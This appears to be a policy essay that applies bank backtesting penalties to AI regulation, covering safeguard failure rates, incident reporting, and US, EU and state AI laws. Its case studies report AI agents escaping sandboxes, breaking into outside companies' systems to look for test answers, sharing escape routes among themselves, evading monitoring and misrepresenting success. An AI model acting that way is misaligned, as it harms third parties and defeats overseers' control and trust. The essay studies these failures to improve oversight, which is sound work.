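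The note also argues that markets moved more violently in 2020 than in 2007–2009. It puts the worst daily fall in the S&P 500 share index at 12%, compared with 6% in the earlier crisis, and the largest daily rise in the VIX, a measure of expected share-price volatility, at 24.9 points, compared with 7.0. But the earlier figures are the cutoff for the most extreme 1% of days over three years, so the note compares the worst day of 2020 with roughly the eighth worst of 2007–2009. The moves in 2020 were extreme, but this comparison overstates how exceptional they were.

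### How regulators suspended the penalty

Without intervention, the exceptions would have raised many banks' multipliers at the next quarterly count. US regulators first let each bank cap its multiplier at its 31 December 2019 level until the end of September 2020, so existing plus factors remained but new exceptions did not raise the multiplier. The cap reduced required market-risk capital by about $3.3 billion, or 9%.

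While the cap was in force, the regulators collected information on the cause of each exception. They then removed every exception between 6 and 27 March (16 trading days) from the banks' counts. They kept exceptions outside those dates because they found that most came from month-end changes in valuations or from risks particular to one bank.

The UK took a less direct approach. On 30 March, the Bank of England's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020) left the higher multiplier in place but let banks offset it by holding an equal amount less capital for "risks not in VaR", the risks their models left out. This kept total capital stable, but a bank whose VaR was proving too low held less capital against the risks its VaR did not measure.

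The Bank of England's *Update to the temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (2020) ended the offset on 30 September. By then the EU had amended its banking rules, which still applied in the UK, in response to the pandemic. UK banks could now exclude exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that did not result from deficiencies in their models. This period was much longer than the 16 days in the US, but banks had to apply for the exclusion.

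The European Central Bank's multiplier for each bank had a quantitative element, based on the number of exceptions, and a qualitative element, based on the supervisor's judgement. On 16 April 2020, the ECB reduced the qualitative element to offset the rise in the quantitative one, and said it would review the change after six months, according to a summary on the legal-news site Mondaq. It wanted banks to keep buying and selling securities for their customers. The change did not affect the count of exceptions, but it gave up some of the extra capital that supervisors had required for other reasons.

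### Whether the relief was justified

Regulators gave two reasons for the relief. One was procyclicality, which means a rule makes an economic swing larger. A bank that loses money in a crash has less capital. If its capital requirement rises at the same time, it may have to sell assets or lend less. When many banks do this together, prices fall further and volatility rises. VaRs then rise, and the losses produce more exceptions.

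The plus factor adds to this because it multiplies a VaR that has itself risen. The example bank has a ten-day VaR of $31.6 million, so in normal markets six exceptions would raise its requirement by $15.8 million. If volatility doubles and the bank's VaR eventually doubles with it, its requirement rises by $94.9 million before any penalty, and the same six exceptions add another $31.6 million. The penalty therefore doubles when capital is hardest to raise. It would also have lasted beyond the crash, because exceptions from March 2020 would have stayed in the count until about March 2021.

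The evidence that this would have done serious harm in 2020 is weaker than the argument suggests. The note doesn't estimate how much trading or lending the $3.3 billion preserved. It also reports that the largest banks made money from trading overall, because their profits on new trades during the crash exceeded their losses on existing positions. So those banks had not lost capital through trading, although they may have expected losses elsewhere, such as on loans. In 2007–2009, by contrast, trading volumes fell sharply and banks made large trading losses.

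O'Brien and Szerszen also found that the VaRs of their five banks rose together in the earlier crisis, as theories of a spiral predict, but the rise took months. They doubted that such a slow adjustment could produce the strong feedback on markets that those theories describe.

The other reason was that the models did not cause the problem. The same reasoning underlies the Basel Committee's 1996 exemption for a regime shift.

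These reasons support different kinds of relief. Procyclicality is a reason to postpone the penalty until markets recover, as the US cap did at first, but not to cancel it. A bank with a poor model could hold the extra capital a year later without making the crash worse. Only the finding that the models were sound can justify removing exceptions from the count permanently.

That finding did not apply equally to every bank. In the Federal Reserve's simulations, a bank with fully up-to-date data and settings would have had six exceptions, all caused by the market. A bank that was late with both would have had 11, five of them caused by its own delays. The ordinary scale would have given the slower bank a multiplier of 4.00. If regulators had subtracted only the six exceptions a good model would have had, its multiplier would have been 3.40, and it would still have had a reason to update its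 data faster. If all 11 fell within the excluded dates, its multiplier stayed at 3.00.

Subtracting a benchmark this way would be difficult, because regulators would have to choose a model and a portfolio for each bank. But it would resemble the peer comparison that Begley and colleagues had suggested. The UK's case-by-case applications could in principle make the same distinction, because a bank would have to show that its model had not caused the exceptions.

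The episode also showed that supervisors will suspend an automatic penalty when many banks fail the backtest together. The Bank of England acted before the end of March, and US regulators capped the multiplier before they had established why the exceptions happened. A bank can therefore expect relief if it fails along with most of its competitors, but faces the full penalties if it fails alone in a quiet year. This gives banks a reason to use similar models and hold similar positions, which makes similar failures more likely in the next crash.

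Credit Suisse's higher multiplier at the end of 2008 shows that a supervisor can keep the penalty in place during a crisis. But large exceptions had begun more than a year earlier, which gave banks time to improve their models, whereas the worst of the 2020 crash lasted a few weeks.

### The new rules and the war in Ukraine

The newer Basel standard removes part of the problem by calibrating expected shortfall to a past period of stress, so the measure doesn't rise just because markets have become volatile. Exceptions can still raise requirements in a crash, but Abboud and colleagues see supervisors' flexibility over the multiplier and desk models as a safeguard.

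This flexibility is harder to apply when a shock affects some banks much more than others. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European banks with large Russian derivatives positions faced possible exceptions and higher capital requirements, as FX Markets' *Fortunes of VAR* reported. Their market-risk managers thought this unfair. The pandemic relief in the EU rules didn't help them, because it covered only exceptions up to the end of 2021. The managers could reasonably say that no model would have predicted the price moves after the invasion. But banks choose how much Russian exposure to hold, and a supervisor could just as reasonably answer that those with few exceptions had held less.

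## What could count as an exception for an AI developer

A supervisor can count a bank's exceptions because the bank estimates its value-at-risk every evening, and the estimate can be compared with the next day's trading result. Few claims in an AI developer's self-assessment have a similar daily test. A regulator could check some of them hundreds of times a day and others only when the next model comes out. An error in the most important claim, the estimated chance of a catastrophe, may not be detectable until a catastrophe happens.

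| Kind of claim | Example | What would count as an exception | How often a regulator could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of a safeguard | This filter lets through at most 1% of harmful requests | A harmful request that gets through | Hundreds of times a day, with test requests |
| Containment of a system under test | The model can't reach the internet during this test | A run in which it does | On every run, if someone examines the logs |
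| Forecast of capability | This model can't do an entry-level researcher's job | Later evidence that it could | A few times per model |
| Chance of catastrophe | The risk is very low | A catastrophe | Almost never |

### A safeguard that fails one time in a hundred

Suppose a developer claims that a filter against requests for help with cyberattacks fails in at most 1% of attempts to bypass it, and a tester makes 250 independent attempts. The arithmetic is the same as for a bank's year of trading days, so the Basel boundaries apply, with yellow starting at five failures and red at ten.

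A bank supervisor gets only one result a day, but someone testing an AI developer's filter might make 10,000 attempts in a few days. A test of that size would nearly always catch a filter that fails 1.5% of the time.

But real attacks aren't independent, because people who find a way past a filter use it again and tell others. Suppose the 250 attempts consist of ten methods, each tried 25 times, and a method either always works or never does. The tester then has only ten independent results. If each method has a 1% chance of working, the filter's average failure rate is still 1%, but there is a 90.4% chance that the tester sees no failures and a 9.6% chance of at least 25, which is deep in the red zone. A developer with an accurate claim would therefore land in the red zone about one time in ten, instead of the three times in 10,000 expected if attempts were independent. A filter with a 3%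 failure rate would show no failures 74% of the time.

The betting method of Wang and colleagues would work better here, because the attempts don't have to be independent. The chance of failure only has to be at most 1% on each attempt, whatever happened on earlier ones. A developer who claimed to meet that limit would be wrong as soon as attackers began to reuse a successful method. Four successful attacks in a row would turn the supervisor's $1 into more than $15, which is above the threshold for strong evidence.

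A low failure rate per attempt also gives little protection against a persistent attacker. At 1%, a person who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The rate depends on whether the developer divides by all requests or only by attacks. If 100 of 10,000 requests are attacks and 20 of those succeed, the filter fails on 0.2% of requests but on 20% of attacks.

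A test of a safeguard in one place can miss that it is switched off in another. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on contractor traffic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 Risk Report. A tester who sent requests through the ordinary product could have found a failure rate below 1% in each of those months.

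Counting errors in real use avoids some of these difficulties. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 sessions in which people used AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) to write software, and reports severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of sessions and of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2%. If a developer had claimed 1% for either, it should have had about 86 cases instead of roughly 172, a difference too large to be explained by chance. The developer would probably dispute what counts as a severe case, a problem that does not arise when comparing a loss of $11 million with a VaR of $10 million.

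### Forecasts of what a model can do

Developers also make claims about what their models can't yet do. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, reviewed the argument and did not think the evidence adequately supported the conclusion. The model scored near the top of most of the relevant tests, so they could no longer show what it couldn't do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

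A regulator can't score an opinion like this unless it comes with a date and a result that would prove it wrong. A developer could instead forecast, before training a model, the range in which its score on each test will fall. Suppose it makes 40 such forecasts a year and expects each range to contain the result 95% of the time. An accurate developer would miss two on average. Under the Basel Committee's 95% rule, the yellow zone would begin at four misses, which an accurate developer would reach in about 14% of years. A developer whose ranges contained the result only 80% of the time would reach four in about 97% of years. The target is 95% because at 99% an accurate developer would usually have no misses in 40 forecasts, leaving little to count.

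These forecasts would tend to fail together too, because a model that is better than expected at one task is often better at others. The developer could also make its ranges so wide that it never missed. A bank that overstates its VaR to avoid exceptions has to hold more capital. An AI developer would face a similar deterrent only if the top of its range determined which safeguards it had to use.

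An AI developer could forecast a system's capabilities accurately and still misestimate its risk. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) that capability test scores are an input to a risk estimate. The estimate must include the likelihood and amount of harm, which also depend on who might misuse the system and how.

### Ten quiet years

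Suppose a developer puts the chance of its systems causing a catastrophe at 0.1% a year, and the true figure is 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%. If the developer were right, it would be 99.0%. A regulator who initially thought the two figures equally likely would give the developer's figure a probability of 52% after ten years without a catastrophe.

If a developer's true risk of causing a catastrophe were 1% a year, its chance of going without one would fall below 5% only after about 300 years. Pooling the records of several companies helps, but not enough. If ten developers each had that risk, there would still be a 37% chance that none of them caused a catastrophe in ten years.

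Developers often describe this risk in words rather than numbers. Anthropic put the overall risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 at "very low but not negligible". METR (2026) agreed in its review, but would have been less confident if people had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. A few weeks without major incidents are some evidence against frequent misbehaviour but almost none about rare disasters. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' or users' intentions) to "low", from "very low" in February. Without numbers, nobody can work out whether the February rating was wrong or the risk had grown since.

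A catastrophe would usually require several things to go wrong, though, and some of those happen often enough to count, so experience can show that an estimate is too low before a disaster happens. Touzet and colleagues recommend setting out each step from the source of a danger to the harm and estimating how likely each step is. Suppose a developer's estimate of 0.1% is the product of a 5% yearly chance that a system escapes its test environment, a 10% chance that nobody notices in time, and a 20% chance that the result is catastrophic. If experience shows that the first two figures should each be 50%, the total rises to 5%, fifty times the developer's estimate.

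Multiplying the probabilities of the steps assumes that the steps are independent. A system capable enough to escape may also be good at avoiding notice, in which case the product understates the risk. Touzet and colleagues found that published estimates tend to neglect such dependencies. The probability of the third step, that an unnoticed escape ends in catastrophe, also remains a guess.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

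A developer can miss a containment failure, even though containment looks like the easiest of these steps to check, since a system under test either reaches the outside world or doesn't. In July 2026, OpenAI took more than a week to notice that its agents had broken into another company.

A few months earlier, from mid-February to mid-March, METR had assessed a related danger in the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that these agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it hard to shut down. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had also tested the sandbox, or sealed computing environment, in which its agents ran.

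The agents were taking tests of hacking skill. They weren't supposed to access the internet or communicate with agents working on other tasks, but they found ways to do both. Some of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for the test answers.

In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents gain disallowed internet access. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and security staff repaired the affected service without realising what the agents had been using it for. OpenAI resumed the tests, and by 11 July the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and the company connected its agents to the intrusion the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a conference talk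 by OpenAI, reports that the company made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

If containment failures counted as exceptions, the first would have come more than six weeks before the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company had a system that monitors agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI found afterwards that the system's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the intrusion.

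The independent investigation could not fill in the earlier record. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the near-misses happened in May and June, outside that period, so what the public knows about them comes from OpenAI.

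The agents' failures were even less independent than human attackers' would be, because the agents shared their discoveries on an improvised message board. Once one agent had a way out, others had it too. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. A regulator who sampled runs from the other 700 tasks could easily have concluded that containment was working.

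### Anthropic's tests of Claude

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have gained internet access. Across six of those runs, the models broke into the real systems of three outside organisations.

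Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The connection was in fact open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that had built the test environment, and neither had checked it properly. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

How serious this record looks depends on what a regulator counts. A 1% allowance would be far too lenient here, because it would permit about 1,400 break-ins. If Anthropic had claimed that at most one test run in 100,000 would lead to a break-in, the expected number over 141,006 runs would be at most 1.4.

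| What the regulator counts | Number | Chance of at least that many if the claim was right |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a break-in | 6 | 0.3% |
| Separate incidents | 3 | 17% |
| Underlying causes | 1 | 76% |

Four of the six runs were attempts at the same test against the same target, and all three incidents came from the open connection. The results are strong evidence against the claim when counted by run, but not when counted by cause. The Basel rules count days, so ten losing positions on one bad day make one exception. An AI regulator would have to choose its unit of counting in advance, or the developer would argue for the most favourable one afterwards.

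The first count was also incomplete. In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a set of runs that its search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In its favourable review in March, METR had treated the model's uneventful weeks in public use as reassuring. METR's statement about public use was accurate, because the January incident happened in a test, but Anthropic's record was already worse than either organisation knew.

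Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had apparently believed that everything they reached was simulated. In September, after a longer analysis, it withdrew that view and concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to risk harm to complete their task. It also said its testing before release "did not warn us" that misbehaviour this severe was possible.

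This resembles a bank's choice to blame an exception on the market or on its model, except that Anthropic corrected itself. The cause would matter under graduated penalties. Closing the open connection would be enough if that was the whole problem, but if the model was also at fault, the developer's assessment of the model was wrong too, and other parts of that assessment may need another look. When Anthropic recreated one of the situations as a simulation, the model responsible for the most serious incident took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A developer could state a rate like this before release and let an outside tester check it, although a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently there than on the real internet.

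In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on 4 August that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the Institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the Institute had deliberately given the model internet access. An outside tester found this error and made it public.

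### When counting punishes disclosure

A bank's large losses appear in its accounts whether or not anyone looks for them. Anthropic found its incidents by searching for them, and the open connection might otherwise have gone unnoticed. Penalizing a developer for every incident it reports would therefore also penalize it for searching.

Suppose a developer discovers a break-in that has a 10% chance of coming to light some other way. If reporting it costs $1 million, the penalty for concealment must be more than $10 million for reporting to be cheaper. This calculation applies only to a developer that knows about the break-in, not to one that has nothing to conceal because it keeps few records or doesn't read them.

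METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. METR found 18 of them in its own tests. Another 24 came from public documents (21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post), and companies shared the other two anonymously. If a regulator set penalties by ranking developers on the public cases, Anthropic would look by far the worst, largely because it had published the most detail.

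Google and Meta contributed none of the 24 public cases. They took part in METR's assessment in February and March, but METR chose not to invite comparisons between companies and did not say who had supplied the two anonymous cases. The list also doesn't show which companies' models were responsible for the cases METR found itself. The list is therefore no evidence that either company's agents behave better than Anthropic's. UBS's nine years without an exception should be a warning against reading too much into a clean record, and UBS at least had to compare its results with its forecasts every day.

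METR's access also depended on the companies' goodwill. Any company could have left the assessment without public notice until it approved the release of its non-public information. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced some of its judgements, including how hard it pushed back on redactions.

A legal duty to report doesn't remove the problem. California requires developers to report safety incidents within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act, which is not yet in force, sets a limit of 72 hours. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that neither law gives the regulator an independent way to verify what it receives. Systems that a developer uses only internally also have no customers or outside researchers who could notice a fault.

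Several proposals would collect better evidence. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR called on companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review the investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers would be able to run the models and study their training data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) uses aviation and healthcare as models, because their formal reporting systems collect near-misses as well as accidents. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* borrows from Basel III, the bank rules that followed the financial crisis, and would send reports of security failures and dangerous capabilities to a government clearinghouse. It would also require stronger safeguards as a developer scales up faster, based on measures such as hours spent on adversarial testing. This works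 like a capital requirement, and a regulator would still need a count of errors to tell whether the measures were right.

Automatic monitoring could make the count of exceptions depend less on the developer's willingness to look for them. METR noted that none of the agents in its 44 cases had effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught all of them. But when Anthropic ran its newer after-the-fact monitors on its own incidents, they missed the most serious one, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

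### How the US nuclear regulator treats faults and near-misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar difficulty, because serious reactor accidents are too rare for a count to be useful and a plant's own staff are often the first to find a fault. But the Commission has inspectors on site who can see monitoring data in real time, so it doesn't depend entirely on what the staff report. Kwon and Casper contrast this with the position of AI regulators.

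Under the Reactor Oversight Process, which the Commission introduced in 2000, plant operators reported a set of indicators every quarter, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. Each indicator had fixed boundaries between green, white, yellow and red. Inspectors' findings also received a colour. For faults that could contribute to a reactor accident, the colour depended on how much the fault had raised the yearly chance of core damage.

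| Colour | Increase in the yearly chance of core damage |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

A table called the Action Matrix set out the consequences of these colours. A plant with only green results received the standard inspections. One or two white results brought an extra inspection, to check that the operator had understood and fixed the cause. A yellow result, or several white ones in the same area, led to a wider inspection that also looked for the same weakness elsewhere in the plant. After a red result or several yellow ones, the Commission examined how the whole plant was run. The Commission would not let a plant in the last column operate. It has since adjusted the details, but the response still escalates in steps. The lower steps are closer inspections,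 whereas for a bank they are higher capital requirements.

The Commission also gave weight to near-misses. When equipment failed without causing an accident, its analysts estimated how likely core damage had been, given everything that had gone wrong. A higher estimate called for a larger investigation. This lets a regulator treat an event that was one failure away from disaster differently from one that several working safeguards would have stopped, even if neither did any harm.

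To do this, the Commission needed a model of how accidents develop at each plant, based on decades of engineering data. AI regulators have nothing comparable, so they would need a simpler rule for grading near-misses. METR's list has one, based on the level of oversight that would have been needed to catch or stop each case.

The colours were not a reliable warning either. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The plant's ratings had not indicated it, and the Commission rated the finding red only after the damage was discovered.

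The Commission did not always punish operators for faults they found themselves. If an operator found a minor violation, recorded it in its own repair programme and corrected it, the Commission normally issued no formal citation. Where its enforcement policy provided for fines, the Commission generally gave one credit for finding the problem and another for fixing it promptly. An operator with both credits usually paid nothing, an operator with one paid the standard fine, and an operator with neither paid double. Failing to make a required report was itself a violation.

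A serious fault, however, normally kept its colour no matter who found it, and the extra inspections followed. A narrow exemption covered old design faults that an operator found through a voluntary search and that did not reflect how it was currently running the plant. Under the same rules, Anthropic would have earned credit for finding its incidents and stopping the tests within a day, but would still have had to accept closer inspection of its test environments. OpenAI would have had a weaker claim to credit, because Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion three days before OpenAI's own alert, and an OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet in May.

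## What regulators can now do when an AI developer's assessment proves wrong

The operator of a US nuclear plant normally has to accept closer inspection after a serious fault, even if its own staff found it. AI developers face no comparable rule. The EU and three US states have passed laws for the most capable models, but the fines are mainly for broken promises, missing documents and false statements. A developer that assesses a risk carefully and honestly but turns out to be wrong will generally not be fined. Governments can also act against a model directly, as the US government did twice in June 2026, once through an export-control order and once through a request.

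### Fines for broken promises

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the law's main duties fall on companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish and follow a framework describing how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, meaning a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage.

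The state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation if the company fails to publish or submit a required document, report a critical safety incident, or follow its framework, or if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

Suppose a developer promises to run twenty tests on each new model, and to add a filter if the tests show that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. It runs all twenty, finds no danger, reports this honestly and releases the model without the filter. A month later, outside researchers show that the model can help someone make such a weapon. The developer has broken none of these rules. But if another developer runs nineteen of its twenty tests on a harmless model and forgets the last one, it has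 failed to follow its framework, and the Attorney General can sue.

A bank's exceptions count against it even if it followed every procedure, and under the 1996 rules a bank in the yellow zone had to show why its multiplier should not rise. In California, by contrast, the Attorney General has to win in court before an AI developer pays any penalty.

Developers also write the promises they can be fined for breaking. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including danger thresholds, safeguards and the company's internal use of its models, but sets no minimum standard for any of them. A promise of "appropriate testing" is harder to break than a promise of twenty tests. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

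Most near-misses fall outside the duty to report. A critical safety incident must involve death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt in the intrusion at Hugging Face, so it could qualify only as deception, and OpenAI could dispute whether its agents had deceived anyone. Legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to an analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They also added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

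New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its penalty clause, in Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, has the same four triggers, but the maximum penalty rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for each later one. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) gives the original maximums as $10 million and $30 million. A developer may still argue that another person or factor was responsible for any harm, much as a bank may blame an exception on the market.

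Illinois adopted the same two amounts in SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026 (Latham & Watkins, 2026). It is the first state to require independent audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The annual audits begin in 2028, and a developer that skips one can be fined. In the version the state Senate passed (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties and how good its internal controls are. The auditor does not have to repeat the developer's tests, so a compliant developer with a wrong assessment could pass.

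Under the same version, from 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement. The penalty for not filing one is $1,000 a day. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the state has no power to refuse it on the grounds that a model is dangerous.

| Law | In force from | Largest fine | Larger for repeat violations? | Power to restrict a model |
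|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Fines since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No fixed scale | Yes |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million | $3 million | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | $1 million | $3 million | No |

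New York and Illinois therefore raise the maximum penalty only once, for violations after the first. Only legal violations count toward the increase, so ten honest errors would not expose a developer to the higher maximum, but filing a document late twice could. None of the three laws defines what counts as a single violation, so a developer that leaves the same promised test out of its assessments of five models could have committed one violation or five.

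In September 2026 California added a different kind of check with SB 813, under which the state will designate independent organisations competent to assess AI risks. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a voluntary framework. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers don't have to hire these organisations, and nobody becomes liable merely for failing to meet a standard. If someone sues a developer over harm from its system, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. Developers hold no designation under SB 813 that the state could withdraw, but by 2028 the state must write procedures for suspending or ending an organisation's designation, including for misleading audit reports or conduct that casts doubt on its competence.

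### What the European Commission can order

The EU AI Act goes further because the European Commission can act on what it finds in the model as well as on what the developer did. The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the US states' threshold, falls into this category. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

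The Commission can begin by requesting documents and information. If these are not enough to show whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If an evaluation raises serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to take measures to reduce it. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before requiring anything, it may open a dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments, and it can make those commitments binding.

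The developer in the earlier example, which ran all twenty tests and missed the danger, could therefore face an order in the EU but no penalty in California. The order corrects the model's safeguards and doesn't depend on anyone's guilt, so it is closer to a plus factor than any of the US fines are.

The Commission can fine a developer only if it intentionally or negligently breaches its duties, refuses access for an evaluation, gives the Commission incorrect or misleading information, or ignores a required measure. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, but no table ties a given number of errors to a given fine. The limit would be $600 million for a company with annual turnover of $20 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

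### The US restrictions of June 2026

US federal law has no equivalent of these powers. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to set up a scheme in which AI companies could voluntarily give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before their broader release (Fortune, 2026). A White House official later told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the order bars any mandatory federal licence or clearance for releasing a model.

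On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. To comply, the company disabled both models for all customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter cited national security without giving details, and the company understood that the government believed it had learned of a way to bypass the models' safeguards.

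The Commerce Department's directive required Anthropic to obtain an export licence before sharing either model with any foreign national (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*). It relied on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and on a regulation about military-intelligence users. An essay for the Harvard Law Review found the use of that regulation odd, because it concerns users from particular countries, such as Russia and China, while the order covered foreign nationals of every country. The essay added that Anthropic had a plausible way to avoid the licence requirement, because the export rules exempt some widely distributed software. The department did not have to show that Anthropic had broken a safety rule or misstated a risk.

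Two weeks later, the department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to named organisations and its own foreign employees, but Tech Policy Press still considered export controls a blunt tool. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards and the release of future models, and report malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

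OpenAI restricted a model without being ordered to. Fortune reported that in late June the company limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request and told the government who they were. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had asked it to stagger the release (Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos*). DW linked the request to concern that foreign militaries and intelligence services could use such models to find weaknesses in software. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, about two weeks later, after what Sam Altman, its chief executive, called "many changes" (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)).

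Officials gave conflicting accounts of what they had done. The White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

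If the bypass was real, it was evidence against Anthropic's claims about its safeguards. But one successful method doesn't show how often a safeguard fails, and a bank with one exception would still be in Basel's green zone. Withdrawing models could also cost a developer far more than any state fine. A developer that earns $10 billion a year, a fifth of it from the withdrawn models, would lose about $100 million in revenue over 18 days offline if customers didn't switch to its other models. That is more than thirty times the highest maximum fine in New York or Illinois. Access for named organisations, a smaller step, came only after the withdrawal, which was the largest.

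### What would a multiplier multiply?

The Basel plus factor is simple to apply because a bank's capital already depends on one number, its model's risk figure. A higher multiplier both raises the bank's costs and increases its protection against losses. AI developers have no such number, so a regulator would have to choose something else to scale.

The table applies the Basel increases, 13% at five exceptions and 33% at ten, to two possible requirements. The other two requirements come in steps that a regulator could match to the zones. The starting values are illustrative.

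| Requirement | Green | Start of yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital against harm, as a share of revenue | 6% | 6.8% | 8% |
| Highest failure rate allowed for a safeguard | 1% | 0.88% | 0.75% |
| Who may use the model | Everyone | Customers whose identity the developer has checked | Named organisations |
| Outside evaluation | Once a year | Every quarter | Continuous |

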